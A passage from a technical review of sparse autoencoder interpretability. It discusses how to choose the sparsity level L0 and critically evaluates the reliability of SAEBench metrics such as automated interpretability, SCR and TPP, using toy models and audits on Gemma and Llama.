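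Even without biases, correlation matters in the three-feature model. One of its conditions for merging features 1 and 2 is

$$p_{12} + p_{123} > p_2 + p_{23},$$

where each *p* is the share of inputs that contain exactly the listed features. This means that feature 1 must be present on more than half of the inputs that contain feature 2. A matching condition applies with the two features swapped.

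Mencattini and colleagues are right that these are not conditions on correlation. Two independent features each present on 80% of inputs meet them. Two features each present on 10% of inputs, and on 40% of the inputs with the other, have a correlation of 0.33 but fail the conditions. But researchers use SAEs because they expect features to be rare. If feature 1 is present on less than half of all inputs but on more than half of those with feature 2, the two are positively correlated. So for rare features in this model, positive correlation is necessary for merging, though not sufficient. In the worked example above, features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.375.

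### Can only the training data remove the trade-off?

Mencattini and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the three-feature case that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error "requires changing the training distribution, not the architecture or the optimizer". They are more moderate in their abstract and conclusion, where they call for data, architecture and optimisation to work together.

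The strong claim is almost true by definition for an SAE on the frontier. The frontier consists of the best SAEs in a class on given data, so no training method can find an SAE in that class with less mixing at the same L0 and error. But trained SAEs may be far from the frontier. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's fifty-feature experiment, lowering L0 to 11 during training produced the correct dictionary, while raising it to 11 left many latents mixed. The correct dictionary has zero error at that L0, so the better training schedule reduced mixing without raising L0 or the error.

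Changing the architecture can also remove mixing without changing the data, though usually with a drawback. Chanin and colleagues did this by adding a second latent to their one-latent SAE. In the positively correlated case, feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs and feature 2 on 12.5%, so separate latents that fire exactly when their features are present raise L0 from 0.25 to 0.375. The error falls to zero. Because L0 rises, this doesn't count as a solution under the strict wording of the claim, but it fully solves the problem for an analyst who can accept the extra active latents.

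Changing the training data also has limits, and Mencattini and colleagues did not test it. If two features merely tend to occur together, researchers could train the SAE on text in which they appear separately more often. But no choice of text can separate features when one implies the other, as "dog" implies "animal". Rebalanced text might help training find single-feature latents, but on ordinary text, where the usual combinations return, those latents would still need the same L0 to reach a given error. This is because the sum of *D* and *R* depends on the text being analyzed, not the text used for training.

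## What do tests on language models show as L0 changes, and can the scores be trusted?

On language models, the best L0 depends on the test. Latents in sparser codes are usually easier to describe, while denser codes preserve more of the model's behaviour and do better on some tests of whether latents separate concepts. Some of these trends are not good evidence about the latents, because two of the scores fail basic checks and the most common measure of interpretability depends on when a latent fires but not on the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

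### Eight scores and their trends

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs in seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. Every SAE trained on 500 million tokens, in the same order, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. The trends below are for the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

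| Score | What it tests | Trend as L0 rises |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well from reconstructed activations | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description of a latent predicts which passages activate it | Often worsens |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
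| Absorption | Whether general latents fall silent on specific cases | Improves |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latent values changes one fact about a subject but not others | Improves, even above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a few latents harms the detection of one concept but not of others | Improves, even above 400 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents corrects a biased classifier | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
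| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous knowledge but not other knowledge | No stated trend |

Sparse probing covers 35 classification tasks, such as identifying the language of a document or the profession in a biography. For each task, the researchers pick the latent whose average value differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a classifier on that latent alone. Scores fell within a narrow range across designs, widths and L0 values, so the peak at moderate L0 is not strong. In 2024, Gao and colleagues described their own version of this test as quite noisy.

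SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it learns gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most related to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is

$$\frac{A_{removed} - A_{biased}}{A_{unbiased} - A_{biased}},$$

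where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the removal, of the same classifier before it, and of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Zero means that the removal did not help, and 1 means that it corrected the bias completely.

TPP uses one classifier for each of several concepts, such as professions. If removing the latents most relevant to "dentist" lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 2, the score is 0.08. The main SAEBench results for SCR and TPP come from removing 20 latents, which the researchers consider a practical number to inspect by hand.

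The unlearning test selects latents that fire often on biology texts about hazardous topics but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and forces them to negative values whenever they fire. The score is the lowest accuracy reached on dangerous biology questions while accuracy on unrelated questions stays at or above 99%. Gemma 2 2B did well enough for the test on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the score is based on that set alone.

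RAVEL and TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, which surprised Karvonen and colleagues because most earlier work had used values between 20 and 200. They suggest that a sparse code forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. This fits the toy models, where latents mixed features when L0 was too low.

For RAVEL, however, better reconstruction could partly explain the trend, and it is a simpler explanation than cleaner latents. The SCR and TPP tests add the original reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so that only those changes affect the result. The RAVEL test leaves the error out, because including it slightly lowered the scores. The language model therefore answers without anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, and a denser code reconstructs more.

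TPP scores are higher for dense codes, but scores on the closely related SCR test are not. This difference is also hard to explain if sparsity simply forces concepts together.

### Designs that change places

When L0 is below 100, the designs rank clearly on loss recovered. BatchTopK is best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences almost disappear, though P-annealing and ReLU still score lower.

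The designs rank differently on other scores. Matryoshka is fifth on loss recovered, but at L0 values from 40 to 200 it has the best results on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. ReLU is last on loss recovered, yet ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the best sparse probing results. The frontier is still useful for identifying the weakest design, since ReLU also does worse than all the others on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but it is much less useful for choosing among the rest.

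*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper reversal with words that have several meanings. Its test contains 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth". In the other half, the meanings differ, as when "space" means outer space in one sentence and a gap in the other. The SAE passes if the latent that fires most strongly on the word is the same in both sentences when the meanings match, and different when they differ.

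Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs on GPT-2 small, by default with 24,576 latents on the fourth layer. Wider dictionaries generally did better, up to a point. ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. This is roughly the reverse of their order on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, and the researchers conclude that a better frontier does not necessarily bring more monosemantic latents.

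F1 is a poor basis for that conclusion, because in this test it counts "same latent" as the positive answer. Suppose an SAE has one latent for the word "space" that always fires most strongly, whatever the meaning, and does the same for every other word. It gets all the matching pairs right and all the differing pairs wrong:

| | Matching pairs correct | Differing pairs correct | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
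| Always the same latent | 100% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| Partly separates meanings | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The SAE that can't distinguish any meanings has the higher F1. A design could therefore rank first because its strongest latents respond to words instead of meanings. Specificity, the share of differing pairs that the SAE gets right, is a better guide. The researchers found that it rose in deeper layers of GPT-2 small, even though reconstruction error was generally higher there.

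The test also uses only the strongest latent. A second latent that correctly marks the meaning doesn't count, whether or not the strongest one is also correct. This affects comparisons across L0, because the test leaves out more latents when the code is denser.

### How much of a difference is noise?

A trend in scores is only useful if repeating the test gives similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also contributed to SAEBench, checked this for six of the tests now in SAEBench. One is a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed.

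Even if two SAEs are equally good, their scores will differ by chance. If *s* is the standard deviation of a single score, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2·*s*. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, Chanin multiplies this by a further 2.78, so a difference is reliable at the 95% level only if it exceeds about 3.93*s*:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
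|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The sparse probing rows use one latent per concept. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero. The same is true with 20 latents removed, the number used in the main SAEBench results. The average score there is 0.045, and the formula gives a smallest reliable difference of 0.063.

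Matryoshka's lead on SCR is larger than noise alone would explain. With 20 latents removed, the noise threshold is about 12% of the score, and Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka led by 30% to 40%.

An SAE's score also fluctuates as it trains, and repeating the test on one finished SAE doesn't measure this noise. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with L0 values of 50 and 100. The audit then compared how far apart the four SAEs' average scores were with how much each SAE's score fluctuated between checkpoints. The differences between SAEs were 14.2 times as large as the fluctuations for mean squared error, 5.4 to 6.6 times for the larger version of sparse probing, and 2.6 times for RAVEL. For automated interpretability they were only 1.8 times as large, although the SAEs differed in both design and L0. A trend in this score over a wide range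 of L0 may well be real, but a comparison of two similar SAEs at a single checkpoint shows very little.

The scores were less reliable for comparing close variants. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested parts each training step used, with three training runs for each version. Only seven of 34 scores differed between versions by clearly more than chance would explain. These were four basic measures from SAEBench's core tests (one of them mean squared error), two variants of the larger sparse probing test, and RAVEL. The rankings from different scores were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four SAEs that differed more.

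Mean squared error is the most repeatable of these measures, but it can still give the wrong latents a better score than the right ones, as it did in the toy models when L0 was too low.

### Scores that get worse with training

Chanin also expected a trustworthy score to improve as an SAE trains. Most did, but SCR and TPP fell when the test removed 500 latents. When it removed 10, TPP rose for all four SAEs, while SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs.

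Training can make latents worse, so a falling score doesn't prove that the test is bad. This happened to the five-feature SAE that started with the correct dictionary. The SAEs on Gemma 2 2B started with random weights, so their latents had more room to improve, but some could still have become more mixed or more absorbed late in training. To tell whether the test or the SAE is at fault, researchers need data where they know the correct latents.

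Chanin therefore ran versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP on synthetic data from SynthSAEBench. The audit covered 35 SAEs in five designs, with L0 values from 15 to 45, and compared each test's ranking of them with two true measures of quality. MCC measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features, and F1 measures how accurately the latents fire. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones:

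| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing ranked SAEs reasonably well by the quality of their directions. It ranked them less well by F1 because the classifier learns its own threshold for each latent. If a latent fires weakly on many inputs without its feature and strongly on inputs with it, the classifier can set the threshold above the weak firings. An analyst reading a list of active latents would still see them. Sparse probing therefore can't detect the loss of precision that dense codes caused in the same synthetic data.

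The test also saturates. With 16 latents per concept, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Why SCR and TPP fail

On SCR with 10 latents removed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat an SAE that Chanin built by hand from the true features. The hand-built SAE's latents fired exactly when those features were present, so no trained SAE could have had better latents. The test was therefore wrong in this case, even though it looks acceptable in the table.

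A small calculation shows one way that perfect latents can lose. Suppose a biased classifier adds 1 for signs of a professor, adds 1.2 for signs of a man and subtracts 1.1. It answers "professor" if the total is above zero. This works on the biased training set, where the two always occur together. On a balanced set, the totals depend on how much of the gender signal the SAE can remove:

| Person | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed |
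|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | 1.1 (right) | 0.5 (right) | −0.1 (wrong) |
| Female professor | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) | −0.1 (wrong) |
| Male nurse | 0.1 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) | −1.1 (right) |
| Female nurse | −1.1 (right) | −1.1 (right) | −1.1 (right) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Removing gender completely leaves only the information about profession, which is the goal of the test. But the classifier still subtracts 1.1, an amount suited to totals that included gender. It now labels everyone a nurse, and the SCR score is zero. An SAE that removes only half of the gender signal scores 0.5. If the researchers reset the threshold after the removal, the perfect SAE would reach 100%. This example shows that cleaner separation need not raise the score, but it doesn't establish what caused the audit's results.

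Removing many latents can also remove unrelated concepts. If a single latent represents gender, a test that removes 500 latents also removes up to 499 that represent something else, possibly including profession. The better an SAE separates concepts, the more unrelated concepts those 499 latents could cover, which could help explain why better SAEs scored lower on SCR when the test removed 500.

TPP fails a different check depending on how many latents are removed. With 10 removed, it rises during training but has almost no correlation with MCC. With 500 removed, it correlates with MCC but falls during training for all four language-model SAEs. With 10 removed, TPP also ranked SAEs more consistently when the test used features beyond the 4,096 that each SAE was wide enough to represent. Chanin infers that the score partly reflects how the latents mix these extra features with others.

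The evidence against TPP is more mixed than the audit's overall conclusion suggests. On three variations of the synthetic data, TPP scores with 10 latents removed correlated with MCC at 0.65 to 0.77. But each variation included only nine SAEs, some of them deliberately damaged, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Chanin recommends using neither TPP nor SCR.

If researchers follow this advice, the case for dense codes weakens. Of the tests, TPP most strongly favored an L0 above 400. But it had a strong negative correlation with F1, which fell as L0 rose in most designs, so TPP may even reward false firings. RAVEL still favors dense codes, though this may be because they reconstruct more. Three of the five scores on which Matryoshka led would remain, namely absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

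### What a judge's score measures

Chanin could not check automated interpretability against synthetic data with known features. The test requires a language model to read passages and describe what they have in common, but synthetic activations don't come from text. RAVEL can't be checked this way either, because it measures changes in a real model's answers.

SAEBench computes the score from 1,000 latents picked at random. GPT-4o mini writes a description of each latent based on passages that activate it, most of them strongly. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, then receives the description and 14 new passages in random order, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Ten of these passages are random, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, and two are drawn with a probability that increases with the latent's value. The score is the share of correct predictions.

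If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge who always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14 passages, or 71%, so the useful range of scores is much narrower than it looks. Chanin gave an SAE random weights and adjusted its threshold to keep L0 at the original level. It scored 69%, compared with 79% for the trained SAE it was based on.

Chanin also took that trained SAE, which had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 125, and shuffled its decoder. Each latent then fired on the same inputs as before but wrote the direction of some other latent:

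| SAE | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing | RAVEL | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 | 0.208 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 | −0.002 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made the reconstructions meaningless but left automated interpretability scores unchanged. This is expected, because the scores depend only on when latents fire. Mixing in a latent's direction can change its score only if the latent also starts to fire on different inputs. The latents' directions could therefore be more mixed at low L0 even though the scores are higher.

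The same gap helps explain why Wang, Hu and colleagues found that the score only weakly predicts how well steering works, since steering depends directly on the decoder.

Even as a measure of when latents fire, the score has several weaknesses. One is that it rarely tests whether a latent fails to fire when it should. Suppose a concept appears in one of every 200 passages, but its latent misses a third of those because a more specific latent has absorbed them. The ten random passages have about a 5% chance of including the concept at all, and the latent fires on the other four, so the judge will almost never be shown a missed case.

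The score could fall as L0 rises even if strong firings remain just as easy to describe, because weak firings can lead the judge to misclassify more passages. In an SAE with 65,536 latents, the average latent fires on about 0.03% of tokens at an L0 of 20 and about 1% at an L0 of 640. If these firings were spread evenly, a random passage of 128 tokens would activate the average latent about 4% of the time at the lower L0 and 71% of the time at the higher one. Real firings cluster in fewer passages, so the 71% figure is too high, but the average latent will still activate in more passages at the higher L0. If a single weak firing counts as activation, a judge whose description covers only the strong firings will get many of these passages wrong.

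That would be a problem for someone who uses the latent as a detector. It matters less to someone who reads only the strongest latents on each token, and it doesn't show that the latent stands for several concepts.

A latent can also score well when it represents several concepts. If it responds to academic citations and Korean text, and the first set of passages includes both, the description can list both, and the judge can then accurately predict when the latent fires. The score measures whether a latent is easy to describe, and latents that are easy to describe are usually but not always monosemantic.

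Finally, the average gives every latent equal weight, so a few frequent latents that are hard to describe will barely change it, no matter how often they appear on an analyst's list.

The score still has some value. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Paulo and colleagues in which such judgements correlated with human ones, and SAE latents scored much higher than a language model's own neurons. But a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. When the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights, automated interpretability was only slightly lower than for SAEs on the trained model, while the difference in sparse probing was much larger. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so a latent could learn to fire on a particular word. Such a latent would be easy to describe even though the network has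 learned nothing.

### Does automated interpretability move in the wrong direction?

Mencattini and colleagues tested the scores differently. They proved that loosening the limits on L0 and error can never raise the lowest polysemanticity an SAE could reach, and from this they derived a test for any score meant to measure polysemanticity.

Take two SAEs, and suppose that one is at least as good as the other on both L0 and reconstruction error, and better on at least one of them. The test assumes that this SAE had to accept more polysemanticity in return. If a score rates it as the *less* polysemantic of the two, that counts as a violation. A perfect score should have a violation rate of 0, and a random one should have a rate of 0.5. The researchers applied the test to published SAEBench results for TopK and ReLU SAEs on Gemma:

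| Score | Violation rate, TopK | Violation rate, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| SCR | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| TPP | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

They conclude that automated interpretability, the most expensive of these scores, is the most misaligned and may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity.

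This doesn't follow from the theorem, which concerns the best SAE within given limits, not every SAE that meets them. The fifty-feature toy model provides a counterexample, because the SAE that reached an L0 of 11 from above learned the correct dictionary and the one that reached it from below did not. If the second SAE's error was above zero, the first had lower error, the same L0 and *less* polysemanticity. A perfect measure of polysemanticity would rank the two correctly, and the test would count that correct ranking as a violation.

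Width makes the problem worse. Among well-trained TopK SAEs of the same width, raising L0 normally lowers the error, so neither SAE in a pair has both lower L0 and lower error, and the test can't use the pair. Pairs of different widths qualify easily, because a wider SAE usually has lower error at the same L0. SAEBench contains SAEs of three widths, and Mencattini and colleagues don't specify in the paper or its appendix which widths they included. If they pooled all three, most of the TopK pairs probably compare a wider SAE with a narrower one.

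The theorem doesn't cover such pairs, since it compares SAEs within one class and a class has a fixed width. The high violation rate would then mostly reflect SAEBench's earlier finding that wider SAEs score better on automated interpretability. Wider SAEs could in fact have less mixing, as those scores suggest. Chanin and colleagues found less hedging in wider dictionaries, although absorption, which adds to mixing, increases with width.

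If the comparison used only one width, most qualifying pairs would include a poorly trained SAE that was worse on both L0 and error. Its latents could easily be worse too. Such cases may be common among the ReLU SAEs, where almost every score has a violation rate above 0.7. A shared cause for these results seems more likely than nearly all the scores being wrong in the same direction.

Mencattini and colleagues also used a second test, which adds each SAE's rank on L0 to its rank on error and correlates the total with the score. Automated interpretability again did worst on TopK SAEs, with a correlation of −0.68 where a perfect score's should be near 1. But the total doesn't change along a frontier of SAEs of one width, so the test can't show whether automated interpretability responds correctly to L0. With six such SAEs, for example, the sparsest has rank 1 on L0 and rank 6 on error, the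 next has ranks 2 and 5, and so on, so the total is always 7.

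## How should an analyst choose an operating point?

No single L0 suits every analysis. On Gemma 2 2B, the best available evidence suggests that mixing is lowest at an L0 near 200. Most published SAEs are sparser than that, and some tasks work well at a much lower L0. An analyst can use this evidence to rule out values that are clearly too low, then test the rest on the task.

### L0 values in released SAEs

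Most analysts use SAEs that someone else has trained, so they choose from a short list of L0 values. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and released the resulting SAEs, which is why the L0 values are unevenly spaced. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository has five SAEs with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values of 21, 39, 77, 166 and 395. Google calls the SAE with an L0 closest to 100, in this case 77, "canonical" and expects it to be "reasonably useful for most tasks".

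Later suites set a target L0 in advance. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, a newer family of language models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides them for Qwen3, Alibaba's model family.

| Suite | SAEs | L0 values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10, 16,000 latents | 21, 39, 77, 166, 395 |
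| Gemma Scope 2 | Every layer of each model | 10, 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Four selected layers of each model | 10, 50, 150 |
| Qwen3 suite | Qwen3-1.7B, 16,000 or 65,000 latents | 80, 160 |

All three teams used the different values to plot fidelity against sparsity. Google's model card for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 and 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most tasks, but adds that the best choice may depend on the use.

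Two results from these suites favour the denser end of the range. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall et al. found that a higher L0 improved fidelity without much effect on automated interpretability scores. These scores often fell as L0 rose in SAEBench, but its SAEs went up to an L0 of 1,000, whereas McDougall et al. stayed at or below 150 and added a penalty that eliminated latents firing on more than 10% of tokens. He et al. found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 generally reduced the damage to the language model's predictions, a benefit an analyst would miss by checking only the variance explained, which hardly changed.

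Karvonen and colleagues describe an L0 of 40 to 200 as typical, and note that earlier researchers found the most interpretable latents at an L0 between 20 and 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that an L0 of about 200 suits their SAEs for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, and that 200 to 250 suits layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the SAEs they surveyed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had an L0 below 100.

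Their estimate is about four times the L0 that Google recommends for Gemma Scope 2. But Google's recommendation is general advice about usefulness, while their estimate comes from a measure of how much the latents overlap.

### Measuring the overlap between latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their measure decoder pairwise cosine similarity. For a dictionary of *h* latents with directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, it is the average size of the cosine similarity over all pairs:

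$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

If several latents contain part of the same extra feature, their directions overlap, and $c_{dec}$ rises. Suppose three latents should stand for three features at right angles, but each also contains some of a fourth feature *g*, at right angles to the others:

- $d_1 = 0.954 f_1 + 0.3 g$
- $d_2 = 0.917 f_2 + 0.4 g$
- $d_3 = 0.866 f_3 - 0.5 g$

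All three directions have length one, and any two share only *g*, so their cosine similarity is the product of their amounts of *g*. The three similarities are 0.12, −0.15 and −0.20. Their average absolute value is 0.47/3, or about 0.16, and it would be zero without *g*. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative similarities from cancelling.

Latents mix features when L0 is too low and, to a lesser degree, when it is too high, so $c_{dec}$ should be lowest in between. In the fifty-feature toy model, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents, it was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, where the latents also mixed features least.

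Chanin and Garriga-Alonso applied the measure to language models by training BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values. They trained three SAEs per value, each on 500 million tokens, and also tested the SAEs on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. On Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{dec}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, with its minimum somewhere in that range.

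They therefore look for the elbow of the curve, the point just before $c_{dec}$ jumps as L0 falls. On both models, the elbow was at an L0 of about 200, where sparse probing performance also peaked. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where they trained on a billion tokens, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The elbow again roughly matched the peak in sparse probing performance.

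The agreement with sparse probing is useful because $c_{dec}$ uses only the decoder's directions, while probing depends on when the latents fire. But each probe in the layer 12 test used 16 latents, and in Chanin's later audit on synthetic data, probes with 16 latents did not score higher on SAEs whose individual latents fired accurately. The agreement therefore supports an L0 of about 200 for reading a concept from a group of latents, but not necessarily from a single latent.

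### What the overlap measure can miss

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider $c_{dec}$ better at ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one too low, than at finding the best value. They advise using it with other tests. $c_{dec}$ agreed less well with sparse probing at high L0, and on Gemma 2 2B many L0 values score about equally well in the flat stretch.

A low $c_{dec}$ also doesn't guarantee that each latent represents a single feature. If features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are at right angles, so are latents along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, and $c_{dec}$ is zero although both latents are equal mixtures. Nor does $c_{dec}$ detect mixing that affects only one latent, because no other latent shares the extra feature.

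Averaging also hides local problems. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If 100 of the latents each had a component of 0.5 along the same extra feature's direction, overlap would rise by 0.25 in only 4,950 pairs, and $c_{dec}$ would rise by about 0.000002. That is tiny compared with the average overlap of about 0.017 between random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, so only widespread mixing can produce a visible elbow.

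Like mixing, absorption produces overlap, since a dog latent that also writes the animal direction overlaps strongly with the animal latent. Related features in the language model could themselves overlap, in which case the correct dictionary wouldn't have the lowest possible $c_{dec}$. An elbow at low L0 could therefore reflect mixing, absorption or both, though a higher L0 tends to reduce either.

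Finding the elbow takes a lot of compute if the analyst has to train the SAEs. Testing ten L0 values with three runs each requires 30 SAEs and 15 billion tokens of training in total, for one layer and one width. The result may not transfer to another width.

Analysts can calculate $c_{dec}$ for released SAEs from the decoder weights alone. They should compare only SAEs of the same design and width. A suite with two or three L0 values may be too small to show an elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the case for the measure is strongest in models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to probe.

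### Other ways to set L0

One alternative chooses the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), who use this principle to look for a reasonable width and L0. In a simple version, the description records which latents are active and the value of each. Suppose each value takes 8 bits:

| Latents | Active | Bits to identify the active latents | Bits for their values | Total |
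|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 32 | 330 | 256 | 586 |
| 65,536 | 24 | 305 | 192 | 497 |

If both SAEs reconstruct equally well, the wider one gives the shorter description. The comparison is fair only under that condition, because an SAE can always shorten its description by leaving out information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the method therefore can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed width. Raising L0 at a fixed width normally lowers the error, so SAEs with different L0 don't reconstruct equally well. Adding the bits needed to describe the error would make them comparable, but when Bricken and colleagues tried a measure of this kind, it didn't match their judgement of which latents were readable.

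Another approach sets L0 separately for each input. Lee and colleagues (2025) assume that the features are as close to perpendicular to one another as possible. The squares of the latents' values should then add up to the squared length of the activation, so their SAE activates latents until the two nearly match.

This rule fails when features overlap. If two features each have a value of 5 and their cosine similarity is 0.5, the activation's squared length is 25 + 25 + 25 = 75. The squared values in the correct code add up to only 50, so the SAE would activate unnecessary latents. If the overlap were negative, it would stop too soon. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that these SAEs seem to have a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical, and that an extra setting in the loss may still affect L0.

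JumpReLU training might itself indicate a suitable L0, since it tended to settle near the true L0 in the toy model. Someone training an SAE could plot L0 against the sparsity penalty and look for a similar plateau, though there may not be one for SAEs trained on a language model.

Anyone who changes L0 during training should start with a high L0, because the toy SAE that started too low never fully recovered. On this evidence, an analyst finetuning a released SAE to a new L0 should begin with one whose L0 is above the target. McDougall and colleagues also started high when they trained SAEs that cover several layers at once, and lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps to keep training stable. They did not test whether this produced cleaner latents.

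Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to automate the search by adjusting L0 during training to minimise $c_{dec}$. Every 100 steps, their procedure estimates how $c_{dec}$ responds to a small change in L0 and adjusts L0 accordingly. It also pushes L0 slightly downwards so that the search doesn't stall on the flat stretch. The procedure worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because $c_{dec}$ is noisy and responds to a new L0 only after many steps, which makes it easy to overshoot.

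### What the reconstruction leaves out

At any practical L0, the SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained. This error can contain features that have no latent, features whose latents didn't activate, and corrections to values the SAE got slightly wrong. Raising L0 mainly reduces the error from inactive latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), who found that SAE errors may be non-linear and pathological, so an analyst shouldn't treat the error as harmless noise.

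The error also depends on the text. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that it was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose quickly. In the residual stream, it kept rising before levelling off. Across several kinds of text, SAEs damaged the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on multilingual parliamentary proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the proceedings fared worst because the training data was mostly English. A published average can therefore mislead analysts about the texts they want to study.

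Even a small error can account for most of an effect. In the four-latent example, the reconstruction of (3, −0.4) was (2.5, 0). The error, (0.5, −0.4), had only 4.5% of the activation's squared length. Suppose a later part of the model multiplies the two entries by 1 and −10 and adds them:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Reconstruction | 2.5 + 0 | 2.5 |
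| Error | 0.5 + 4 | 4.5 |

The error supplies 64% of the result because the later computation depends heavily on a small entry in the activation. An explanation that used only the active latent would miss most of that result.

Whether an analysis must include the error depends on what the analyst does with the latents. Reading or detecting them doesn't require it, because neither task uses the reconstruction. Steering by adding a direction to the original activation leaves the error in place automatically. But an analyst who changes latent values and passes the decoder's output to the model should add the original error back, as the SCR and TPP tests do:

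$$x_{new} = \hat{x}_{new} + (x - \hat{x}).$$

If the error contains part of the concept that the edit is meant to remove, including the error leaves that part in place. This may be why an edit fails with the error included but works without it. Leaving out the error may also have damaged the model, so the analyst should run both versions.

When tracing a computation, the analyst should also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate source alongside the latents, and report how much of the effect passes through it.

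### Choosing L0 for four uses

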